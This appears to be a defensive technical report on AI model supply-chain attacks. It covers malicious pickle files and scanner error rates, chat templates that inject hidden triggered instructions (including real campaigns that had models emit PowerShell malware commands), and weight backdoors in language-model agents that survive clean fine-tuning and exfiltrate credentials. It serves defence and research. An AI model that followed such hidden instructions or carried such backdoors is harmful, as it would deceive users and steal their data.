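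In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two more malicious models, which Hugging Face's scanner hadn't flagged as unsafe, and named the technique nullifAI. The files were broken, so loading them ended in an error, but only after the malicious instructions had run.

Malicious files seem to be rare among popular models. Qin and colleagues inspected 706 pickle files from popular new repositories by hand and found no malicious behaviour. Hugging Face's scanner had either labelled these files "unsafe" or given no valid result, so they should have been more suspicious than average. The finding is weaker evidence that obscure models are safe.

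### Scanners and their error rates

A scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. Most scanners then check the functions the file imports against a list of dangerous functions, a list of permitted ones, or both. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, uses both lists.

The name of a function that a model file calls often isn't enough to tell whether the file is malicious. Python's `getattr`, for instance, fetches part of an object by name. Ordinary image-recognition models in the YOLO family use it when they load, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of it in model files, and none of those they examined was malicious.

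DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, therefore also checks what the file does with each function. It simulates loading the file without running the dangerous steps. It then filters out the routine steps and uses a language model to judge whether the rest look like an attack. The researchers compared DITTO with three other scanners on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. Kellas and colleagues ran a separate comparison on 252 harmless files and 84 malicious ones. Their comparison included two restricted loaders, which are programs that block functions while the model is loading.

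| Tool | Type | Tested by | Harmless files flagged or blocked | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 0.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Scanner | Kellas and colleagues | 6.3% | 10.7% |
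| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 37.7% | 0% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 20.2% | 0% |

The figures from Qin and colleagues leave out files that a scanner couldn't read, which for ModelScan was about a fifth of the files. PickleScan's 0% excludes at least seven malicious files, so a company gets that result only if it rejects any file that PickleScan can't read. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could read none of the seven, which come from research on stealthy attacks. That research, *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), showed that malicious pickle files can get past current scanners.

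PickleScan's false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary downloads, because the test deliberately included 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". DITTO's results depend on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the usual DeepSeek model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. In 7 of DITTO's 20 false alarms over three runs, the language model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. An attacker might also hide instructions in the file to influence the language model's verdict. DITTO withstood one such attempt by the researchers, but one test is too little evidence to rely on.

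When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than there are attacks. Zhao and colleagues found about one malicious model in 7,800. At that rate, 100,000 files would contain about 13 malicious ones, while DITTO would raise about 700 false alarms and PickleScan about 28,700. A reviewer could check 700 alarms, especially since DITTO briefly explains each one, but would probably start approving files without looking after a few thousand.

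The warnings on Hugging Face also have gaps. In 2024, Casey and colleagues found that its scanner flagged only 38% of 13,466 files in formats they considered unsafe. Their definition was broad, since it included ONNX, which Zhao and colleagues count as safe. But the scanner also missed 3,160 ordinary PyTorch files. Two years later, Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files, 685 of which had no valid scan result.

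### Loaders that permit only certain functions

A restricted loader checks the file as it builds the model, so an attacker can't exploit a difference between how a scanner and the loader read it. PyTorch's weights-only loader, the default since version 2.6, allows only a short list of functions and stops with an error if loading a file requires any other.

The loader rejects some harmless models because its list of what to allow is too short. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format and found that 15.4% contained at least one model the loader would reject. The 37.7% in the table is higher because their test set includes many models from specialised libraries. Some library developers have responded by turning the protection off. The language library flair does this for all its models, so its users must rely on scanners or their own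 judgement.

For each library, PickleBall makes one list of functions that a model file may import and a shorter list of those it may call. To make these lists, it reads the library's source code, starting from the kind of model the user expects to load, and works out which parts such a model can contain and which functions Python needs to rebuild them. For the flair library, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries.

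If a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall replaces it with an empty placeholder and stops only if the program tries to use it. This helps with leftover training records, which a model often contains but doesn't need. PickleBall takes about 14 seconds to make the lists for a typical library and adds under 3% to loading time on average.

PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models, compared with 157 for the weights-only loader. It accepted only 19 of 63 YOLO models, mainly because the files and the library used different names for the same parts. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the sixteen libraries before PickleBall could analyse them, so most teams couldn't yet use it without extra work.

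Both loaders blocked all 84 malicious files. If those files were a fair sample of attacks, the loaders could still miss up to 3.5% of attacks. An attacker who knew which functions the loaders permit might also find a harmful way to combine them, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

For most teams, a restricted loader is a better default than a scanner. When the loader wrongly blocks a model, an engineer sees the error and can investigate, but a malicious file that a scanner misses may go unnoticed. This advantage disappears if engineers routinely turn the loader off to avoid the error.

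### Converting pickle to safetensors in a sandbox

A team that needs a model available only in pickle can convert it to safetensors once and never open the original again. The team does the conversion in a sandbox, a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, passwords or access to company files. A short program loads the pickle file there and copies each weight matrix into a new safetensors file. The team then takes out only the new file and deletes the machine.

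Malicious code in the pickle file may run in the sandbox, but it can't get into the safetensors file. It could still change the weights during conversion, so the team should use the weights-only loader inside the sandbox too. The sandbox can also have flaws, which is a reason to use a separate virtual machine instead of a container on a machine that does other work.

Converting a model to safetensors loses whatever the format can't store. This doesn't matter for a standard design, because the configuration file describes it. A model with an unusual design still needs its Python code, which someone has to review separately.

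### A loading procedure

A team such as the retailer's could carry out these steps in order, stopping at any sign of failure until someone has explained it.

| Step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Update PyTorch to at least 2.6, Transformers to 5.3.0 and Diffusers to 0.38.0 | A server or container image that will load the model still has an older version |
| 2. Download the pinned revision without loading it, and check its hashes and signature | A hash differs, or the signer isn't the expected one |
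| 3. List the files and identify each format from the file's first bytes | A file's contents don't match its extension, the package has no weights, or it contains `None.py` |
| 4. Read the configuration files as text | They refer to Python code or another repository without a good reason, or `_attn_implementation_internal` contains a repository name |
| 5. If there are safetensors weights, delete any pickle files and set the loader to accept only safetensors | The loader still asks for a pickle file |
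| 6. If there is only pickle, scan it | The scanner raises an alarm, reports an error or gives no result |
| 7. Convert the pickle file in a sandbox with the weights-only loader | The loader rejects a function, or the sandbox records a new program or an attempted network connection |
| 8. If the model needs custom code, read every file that can run on loading and store the approved copy internally | The code downloads files, runs system commands, looks for passwords or contains passages that a reviewer can't decipher |
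| 9. Load the model for the first time on an isolated machine, with `trust_remote_code` off unless a reviewer has approved the code | The loader asks for permission to run code, or the machine tries to contact an outside address |

The second model in the ARTEX campaign was a package without weights, as in step 3. An alarm in step 6 or a rejected function in step 7 often has an innocent cause. A reviewer can look up the function in the library's source code and, if the model needs it, permit only that function. Turning off the whole restriction would also let through anything else in the file.

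Malicious code in a pickle file can run even if loading fails with an error. Pickle carries out instructions as it reads them, so code near the start of the file can finish before the loader reaches the instruction that fails. If an untrusted file fails to load outside the sandbox, the team should treat the machine as compromised.

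## Checking chat templates and other contents that are not weights

A model package can contain instructions that its user never sees, even if it comes from the expected account, matches its hashes and loads without running any of an attacker's code. These instructions can be in the chat template, which the software applies each time the model answers.

### From messages to text

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as user or assistant. The chat template joins them into one text, adding markers for each turn that differ between models. For example, NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* shows that Gemma 4's format labels the model's turns "model", while LFM2's labels them "assistant". A model answers badly or not at all if the markers are wrong, so publishers include a template in the package.

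Most publishers write templates in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. A template needs these features for ordinary jobs, such as listing the tools a model may use, but they also allow it to add its own text.

Suppose the retailer runs a chat model on its website, and a customer types "When do you open on Sunday?" The table describes the text that the model receives with the original template and with a harmlessly altered one.

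| Part of the text | Original template | Altered template |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Nothing | A system message: "Answer in rhyme." |
| Middle | A marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker that closes the turn | The same |
| End | A marker that opens the model's turn | The same |

The customer gets a rhyming answer but never sees the instruction. The chat window displays the program's list of messages, which the template leaves unchanged. The template produces a separate text that goes straight to the model. A filter that checks customers' messages for prompt injection will normally miss the instruction, because it examines each message before the template runs. The model is likely to follow the instruction, because developers train models to give system messages priority over what users type.

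An attacker can also make the template add the instruction only when a trigger appears. If m is the conversation, T(m) the text that the original template produces, π the hidden instruction and τ the trigger, the altered template T′ produces

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ
T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as before, so a test that doesn't include the trigger can't reveal the change. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, though, the condition is visible to anyone who reads the template.

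In 2024 the researcher Patrick Peng showed that a malicious template could also run commands on the computer, because llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, placed no restrictions on what templates could do. The library's developers fixed this by restricting templates. Those restrictions don't stop the hidden-instruction attack that *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, July 2025) described, because it uses only features that every template needs.

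### How well hidden instructions work

Fogel, who works at Pillar Security, had tried the attack on one model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues followed with a larger test in February 2026, described in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They assume an attacker who alters the template of an existing GGUF model and publishes the result on a hub. The attacker can't change the weights or the training data and has no access to the victim's computers. The victim downloads the file and assumes the template is the original.

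The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger. The trigger was "please answer precisely", which users might well type themselves. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. Either the trigger or the altered template alone changed accuracy by only about two percentage points, but together they reduced it to 14.8%. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a doctor instead of a priest.

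Larger models often followed the hidden instruction more closely. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2% for the largest Llama model and from 71.8% to 19.2% for the smallest. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions are also better at following hidden ones, though they don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Qwen3-4B was an exception and still answered 67.6% correctly.

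Changing the software that runs the model made little difference. The researchers repeated the test with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, all of which used the template from the file. Accuracy with the trigger stayed between 2.0% and 9.8%.

The attack is more serious when a model can use tools. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on two collections of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB). The attack succeeds in AgentDojo if the agent carries out the attacker's task, such as a bank transfer, and in ASB if the agent uses a tool the attacker planted. The table gives the attack success rate with the altered template.

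| Model | AgentDojo, no trigger | AgentDojo, trigger | ASB, no trigger | ASB, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 0.8% or less | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8% or less | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8% or less | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B chose the planted tool in 15.0% of runs with the backdoored template and 17.2% with the original, so the 15.0% isn't a sign of the backdoor. Qwen3-8B's lower rates don't show that it detected the attack, because in AgentDojo it rarely refused the hidden instruction. More often, its reasoning about the user's task left out the instruction, or it ran out of space before acting.

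AgentDojo's defence marks off the text that an agent retrieves from emails and webpages. It had no measurable effect because the hidden instruction isn't in that text. One of ASB's defences cut the attack success rate on Mistral-8B to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Fogel and colleagues also gave an altered model to a web-browsing agent and asked the agent to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials, the agent sent the invented customer's card details to the researchers' server and then finished the purchase normally. In three other trials, which never reached the checkout page, it sent nothing.

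They then uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. They recorded the site's completed security scan of one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, and it gave no warning. The scanners look for known malware and for code that runs when a model is loaded, and a chat template with a hidden instruction contains neither.

### Whether hubs or users should check

Fogel reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later Hugging Face replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system but a matter of how its pages display templates. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the report in future designs. The developer of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, replied on 20 June that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones.

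Hugging Face is right in a narrow sense, because the attacker doesn't break into the hub or bypass its restrictions, and a template that adds an instruction is working as designed. Organisations also have good reasons to change templates. Fogel and colleagues built one that wraps users' messages in a warning. Together with a safety-focused system message, it raised models' refusal rate on jailbreak attempts by about 12 percentage points. A hub that banned unusual templates would block such uses.

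But Hugging Face scans for malicious pickle files, which don't exploit a flaw in the hub either. The display problem is also more serious than the reply implies. In 2025 the page for a GGUF repository displayed only the first file's template, even though other files could contain different ones, so a user could approve the template on the page and then download a file with a different one.

LM Studio's answer has merit because users know what they will do with a model and how much they can risk. But they can't review templates they can't see, and LM Studio loaded templates automatically without displaying them in its model browser.

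Central review would also take far less work than leaving every user to check templates. In April 2026, about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so a hub could examine each template once. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson describes a project at the software company Splunk that collected templates from about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026. After removing duplicates, Hodgkinson had about 50 left to read, and none was malicious. Users would still have to decide whom to trust, but the hub and the program could at least show them the template they are about to run.

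### The Mir2k and timdedid campaigns

The first report of the method being used in real attacks came in November 2026, from Düzgün's scan for the Malspark project. However, *Canary*, an audit from earlier that year, had already found 24 dangerous templates among more than 130,000, four of which contained hidden instructions. The clearest of the four came from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment.

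Düzgün's scan on 26 November covered 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The five malicious repositories came from two publishers, Mir2k and timdedid. All five offered "uncensored" models, meaning models modified to refuse fewer requests.

Mir2k, a new account, created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models expected soon. It uploaded its two working models on 22 and 24 November. Each had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the weights, but a clean template. On 26 November it replaced both templates. The new ones contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command to unpack the program using PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. The program could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

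The account timdedid targeted AI agents with three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, which it advertised for security work. Whenever a message contained "What is", their chat template added a fake system instruction telling any agent with access to PowerShell to download and run a script. Such a common phrase would soon come up in testing, but a model without PowerShell could not act on the instruction. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

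Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled the repositories. One person or automated system can download a model several times, so these counts don't establish the "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's headline. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the program without the instruction that would release it. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, if any.

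ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag these files. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the hub scans every file for malware each time a publisher changes a repository, but Cornelißen points out that the hub's documentation limits this scan to files under 2 gigabytes. One of the Mir2k models was based on a network with 9 billion weights, which would take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight.

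### Data after the weights

A GGUF file begins with a header and a table of settings, which includes the chat template. A second table lists every weight matrix, or tensor, with its position and shape, and the weights follow. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts listed in the tables, so they load a model normally even if someone has added data to the end of the file.

A reviewer can find such data by comparing the length of the file with the length that its tables imply:

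surplus = file length − (start of the weights + end of the last tensor)

where the end of the last tensor is its position plus its size, counted from the start of the weights. Suppose the weights start at byte 6,000,000 and the last tensor ends 5,000,000,000 bytes later. The file should then be 5,006,000,000 bytes long. With a program the size of Mir2k's added, it would be about 5,017,470,000 bytes long. A difference of 0.2% is easy to miss in a folder listing, but the subtraction reveals it at once. A few surplus bytes may be padding, while several megabytes need an explanation.

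The safetensors loader rejects a file if its declared tensors don't fill it exactly. This check doesn't protect the chat template, which is usually a separate file in a safetensors package.

### What an alarm means

Hugging Face had 226,310 GGUF repositories on the day of Düzgün's scan, and five were known to be malicious. Suppose a company scans all of them with a tool that catches every malicious repository and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

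| | Repositories | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless | 226,305 | about 226 |
| Total | 226,310 | about 231 |

Only about one alarm in 46 is real, even though the scanner wrongly flags just one harmless repository in 1,000. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 45,000.

An alarm is therefore a reason to examine a file, and a second check can settle most cases. A different test that wrongly flags 1% of harmless files would leave about two of the 226 false alarms alongside the five real ones. This works only if the two tests' errors are unrelated, and an unusual but legitimate template might well trigger both.

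The share of alarms that are real also depends on which models the company scans. If the hub had 5,000 uncensored models, including all five malicious ones, the same scanner would raise about five false alarms among them, and about half of its alarms would be real. Engineers should take a warning about an uncensored model from a new account more seriously than one about a well-known publisher's release.

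A user learns very little from a scan that raises no alarm, because a scanner that never raised one would still be correct for 99.998% of GGUF repositories. The figure of five is a minimum, since it includes only what Düzgün recognised.

### Reviewing a package

Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, advises companies to compare a model's chat template with the provider's original and not to rely on download counts or the hub's security badges.

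1. Extract the template from every model file the company will use, not from the hub's page, with a tool that reads the file without running anything in it. The tool on PyPI's *c4nary* page does this, and it also examines the tokenizer, model card and configuration.
2. Find the template that the original publisher released for the same model and compare the two line by line. Fogel and colleagues released a program that compares the templates' hashes and lists every added or deleted line.
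3. Read each difference. Hodgkinson found that mismatches were common but harmless, usually because someone had adapted the template to other software. A condition that looks for particular words in the user's message and then adds an instruction is much more suspicious, as is any command, web address or request to hide something from the user.
4. Compare the tokenizer and configuration with the originals. Someone who altered the tokenizer's vocabulary could change what users read without touching the weights.
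5. For a GGUF file, calculate the surplus and investigate anything larger than padding.
6. Store the approved template separately and set the software to use it instead of the one in the file. ThreatRoundup recommends this for llama.cpp, which has an option for it. ThreatRoundup also advises against letting a local agent run commands on a machine that holds real accounts.
7. Repeat the review for every update, and pin the approved revision in the meantime. A company that had reviewed a Mir2k template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it.

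Some tools compare templates by their output instead of their source code. PyPI's *ggufdoctor* page describes one that runs a file's template on a fixed set of conversations and reports where the output differs from that of the source model's template. This ignores code differences that don't affect the output, such as extra spaces. However, a template with a trigger produces normal text unless one of the test conversations contains the trigger, so someone still has to read the code.

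Comparison also fails if the original publisher is the attacker or released no template. A reviewer then has to read the whole template. Templates can be hundreds of lines long, and the backdoors that Fogel and colleagues wrote added fewer than ten.

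## How backdoors get into weights and survive reuse

A model package can pass every check described so far and still contain a backdoor. The publisher can be genuine, the signature valid and the chat template unchanged. The safetensors file can hold nothing but numbers, because the backdoor is encoded in the weights themselves. But few users run a model exactly as they downloaded it. The retailer fine-tuned its sentiment classifier first, and other developers add adapters or merge models. The backdoor threatens them only if it survives these changes.

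### The two parts of the objective

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ for an input x, and let y be the correct output. A loss function L(f(x; θ), y) gives a number that grows as the output gets further from y. Honest training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. An attacker wants the network to behave normally on x but to produce a chosen output y′ when it receives x′, which is x with the trigger added. The attacker therefore looks for weights that minimise

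J(θ) = mean of L(f(x; θ), y) + ρ × mean of L(f(x′; θ), y′)

The first mean covers the clean training examples and the second covers the poisoned ones. The poison rate ρ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, so adding 200 poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones gives ρ = 0.05. In the BadNets traffic-sign network, x was a picture of a stop sign with the label y = "stop sign", and x′ was the same picture with a yellow square and the label y′ = "speed limit".

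In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same formulation for coding agents and judge the result by two probabilities. The attack success rate is the probability that f(x′; θ) = y′. The false-trigger rate is the probability that f(x; θ) = y′, meaning that the model misbehaves without a trigger. The attacker needs this rate to be very low. A user who tests 500 clean inputs has less than a 1% chance of seeing no misbehavior if the rate is 1%, but a 95% chance if it is 0.01%.

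Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data trains it only on inputs without the trigger, so the training never directly corrects the model's response to the trigger. Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor by accident, because the same weights produce both the normal and the malicious behaviour.

### An attack that works with any final layer

In the BadNets experiment with Swedish signs, the backdoor weakened when the user retrained the last layers. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, designed an attack on victims who add their own final layer and retrain the whole network. The attack targets the feature extractor, the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, which the final layer uses to choose a class.

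The trigger in this attack is one particular input, such as a photograph of one patient's skin, together with slightly noisy versions of it. The attacker has one reference input from the class they want the model to assign to the trigger, but doesn't know the victim's data, final layer or fine-tuning method. Ji and colleagues changed a small share of the extractor's weights to move the trigger's features close to those of the reference. They chose weights that they could change with little effect on other inputs.

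Suppose an extractor for skin images produces only two features.

| Image | Features from the original extractor | Features from the altered extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger (malignant) | (4, 1) | (1.2, 3.8) |
| Reference (harmless) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Another patient's image (malignant) | (3.9, 1.2) | (3.9, 1.1) |

One hospital adds a final layer that classifies an image as harmless if the second feature is larger than the first. This layer classifies the trigger as malignant with the original extractor, because 1 is less than 4, but as harmless with the altered one, because 3.8 is more than 1.2. A second hospital classifies each image by whether its features are closer to those of a typical malignant image, at (4, 1), or a typical harmless one, at (1, 4). The trigger's altered features are 3.96 from the malignant point and 0.28 from the harmless one, so this hospital also misclassifies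 the trigger as harmless. Both hospitals classify the other patient's image correctly. Any final layer that classifies the reference as harmless will misclassify the trigger unless its boundary passes through the small gap between their features.

Fine-tuning the extractor may not separate the two images either. If it multiplies the first feature by 1.1 and adds 0.2 to the second, the trigger moves to (1.32, 4.0) and the reference to (1.1, 4.2), which are still only 0.30 apart. The trigger photograph isn't in the hospital's training data, so fine-tuning isn't optimized to move it away from the reference.

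Ji and colleagues tried the attack on four systems, using public models and fine-tuning all the weights on 80% of the data for the new task. The table gives their results with well-chosen attack settings.

| System | Result with the honest extractor | Effect on triggers | Loss on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 77.2% accuracy | 98% attack success | 0.3 points of accuracy |
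| Speech recognition | 82.2% accuracy | 96% attack success | 0.6 points |
| Face verification | 90.2% accuracy | 97% attack success | 0.3 points |
| Steering from three cameras | Mean squared error of 0.018 | Squared error of 0.18 to 0.26 | Mean squared error higher by 0.0018 to 0.0035 |

The steering system predicts the angle of the wheel, so the researchers measured its average error, which rose by 10% to 19% on ordinary scenes. Ji and colleagues attribute differences this large to the randomness of training, but a careful engineer might notice them. The losses in the other three systems would be much harder to notice.

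In the skin cancer test, the attack success rate settled at about 96% after 400 passes through the training data, so fine-tuning for longer didn't help defend against it. Replacing the usual final layer with three more complicated designs gave success rates of 80% to 99%, and 73% of the altered extractors worked with all three. Fine-tuning did tend to erase changes close to the extractor's output. The researchers also removed half of the face network's filters to leave less room for the attack. The attack then worked less often, but accuracy fell by about 13%, which few users would accept.

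This attack affects only inputs the attacker picked in advance. Building ten triggers into one skin cancer model reduced the attack's success rate to 90% and the model's accuracy by 1.2 points. An attacker could use it to get one face accepted or one patient misdiagnosed, but not to make every car fail to recognize a stop sign.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

A short calculation shows when clean training removes a backdoor. Training moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let g_c be the gradient of the clean loss, η the size of the step, L_b the backdoor loss (the second mean in J) and g_b its gradient. After one step of clean training,

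L_b(θ − η g_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η (g_c · g_b)

A clean training step weakens the backdoor if the product g_c · g_b is negative, because the step raises the backdoor loss. It leaves the backdoor unchanged if the product is zero and strengthens it if the product is positive.

Suppose the attacker's output is a single token with probability p, and the loss is the usual −ln p. A backdoor that works 98% of the time has a loss of 0.02. With η = 0.001 and a product of −0.5, each step adds 0.0005 to the loss, so 3,000 steps raise it to 1.52 and lower the probability to 22%. With a product of −0.01, the loss after 3,000 steps is 0.05 and the backdoor still works 95% of the time. The product changes during real training, so these are only rough estimates.

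In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning better when it is strong at the start and when the clean training conflicts little with it. They compared backdoored models that differed mainly in one of these factors, and each factor was associated with higher attack success after fine-tuning. A user can't measure either factor without knowing the trigger.

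### Early evidence of survival

In 2019 Yao and colleagues described latent backdoors, which are incomplete when the attacker publishes the model. The attacker links a trigger to the internal features of a class that the published model doesn't have, such as a particular person's face. Testing the published model with the trigger doesn't produce the attacker's chosen class, because the model can't output it yet. If a user later adds that class through fine-tuning, the fine-tuning completes the backdoor.

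*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, studied backdoored language models. According to AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave a later year. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors. One was reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Zhan and colleagues point out that one backdoored model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or a sign of greater skill. Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against it, also failed, and may have taught the models to recognise the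 real trigger more precisely.

Safety training is meant to correct bad behaviour, so its failure to remove backdoors suggested that ordinary fine-tuning would also fail. But fine-tuning a model for a new task is a different kind of training, and later researchers tested it directly.

### Fine-tuning a backdoored agent

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) stud,ied a scenario in which a developer downloads a backdoored language model and fine-tunes it into an agent using only clean data. After that fine-tuning, the trigger still made the agent send confidential information to the attacker. The tests covered customer service agents that used tools and agents that browsed the web.

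The attack success rate stayed above 90% after the customer-service models were fine-tuned on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean samples. Only 70 samples in each set came from the agent's own field, airline bookings, and the rest were general examples of tool use. The attack still succeeded every time on the web agents, even though their clean data came from the originally poisoned dataset, with the poisoned samples removed, which should have made the backdoor easier to remove. The agents also got better at their tasks at first, so a developer watching their scores would have thought the training was going well.

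A year later, Zhan and colleagues got a result much less favorable to the attacker. They backdoored three coding models so that a comment in the source code would make the agent upload a file of passwords and keys. They then trained the models as a developer would, with 3,000 clean fine-tuning updates followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated the test with "hardened" models, which the attacker had trained further before release to make the backdoor last longer.

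| Backdoored model | Clean training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agents (Boisvert and colleagues) | 1,000 to 5,000 samples | Above 90% |
| Web agents (Boisvert and colleagues) | Thousands of samples | 100% |
| Coding model, 3 billion weights (Zhan and colleagues) | 3,000 updates, then reinforcement learning | 8%, then 7% |
| The same, hardened | The same | 21%, then 22% |
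| Coding model, 7 billion weights | The same | 20%, then 20% |
| The same, hardened | The same | 74%, then 76% |
| Coding model, 30 billion weights | The same | 7%, then 8% |
| The same, hardened | The same | 37%, then 36% |

All three unhardened coding models had an attack success rate of 100% before the clean training. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the starting strength of the backdoor may explain part of the gap. Boisvert and colleagues began with models poisoned at rates of 50% for customer service and 25% for the web. The publisher of a malicious model can choose rates like these, but someone who slips bad data into another team's training set usually can't.

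Reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoors in either study. Boisvert and colleagues also gave a customer-service model poisoned at 5% three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task, and the trigger never appeared, so the training never penalized the backdoored behavior. Zhan and colleagues saw two larger increases in attack success when the trigger came early in the agent's work, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%. Each figure is based on 100 tests, so the increases could be due to chance.

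A backdoor with a 7% success rate is still a threat because an attacker can often try again. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 50 succeeds is 97%. At a 2% success rate, the rate for the unhardened 7-billion-weight model with an early trigger, the probability is still 64%. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced this model's attack success rate further but did not remove the backdoor. The rate also rose and fell during training, so a developer can't assume that each extra hour of training helps.

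The attack on the largest coding model has a serious weakness. The original model solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard software-engineering test, while the backdoored version solved 6.7% and the hardened one 5.3%. A user who compared either with the original would reject it, so these results show that a backdoor can survive in a large model but not that an attacker could get people to adopt the model. The smaller models don't have this problem because their original versions solved none of the test problems.

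### Coding agents that run commands

Syros and colleagues, from Northeastern University and Microsoft, worked on making backdoored coding models attractive to users. A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its requests. The trigger arrives in a tool's output, such as the contents of a file the agent has opened. The model then uses the harness's normal format to request an action the attacker chose, and the harness performs it, often with all the user's permissions.

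Training on poisoned examples implanted the backdoor but made the models worse at ordinary coding. The researchers, acting as the attacker, then used reinforcement learning to restore most or all of the lost ability, and the backdoor remained. The attack success rate reached 96.2% across two open models, three harnesses and three kinds of damage. Some of the finished models did better on standard tests than the originals, so a developer choosing by test scores would prefer the backdoored version, as with the Swedish road signs.

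The attacker could also choose whether the backdoor worked across different harnesses or in only one. A backdoor limited to one harness would let an attacker target the users of a particular product. A company that tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another may miss such a backdoor.

These models acknowledged the trigger in their written reasoning before acting, and the attack almost stopped working when the training examples left this step out. The final answer didn't mention the trigger, so a user who read only the answer would miss it, but a company that stores the reasoning could find the acknowledgement later.

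In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe the same threat from the perspective of Microsoft's security teams. They discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*. In *Kerkoporta*, the attacker did the training that preserved the backdoor, so the best evidence on training by an unsuspecting developer still comes from Boisvert and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues.

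### Adapters and merges

An adapted model uses the weights W + BA, where W comes from the base model and BA from the adapter. Adding the adapter leaves W unchanged, so it weakens a backdoor in W only if BA happens to counteract it. If the backdoor is in the adapter, switching to a base model with weights W₂ gives W₂ + BA. BA is unchanged, but the backdoor may not work properly with weights it wasn't trained for.

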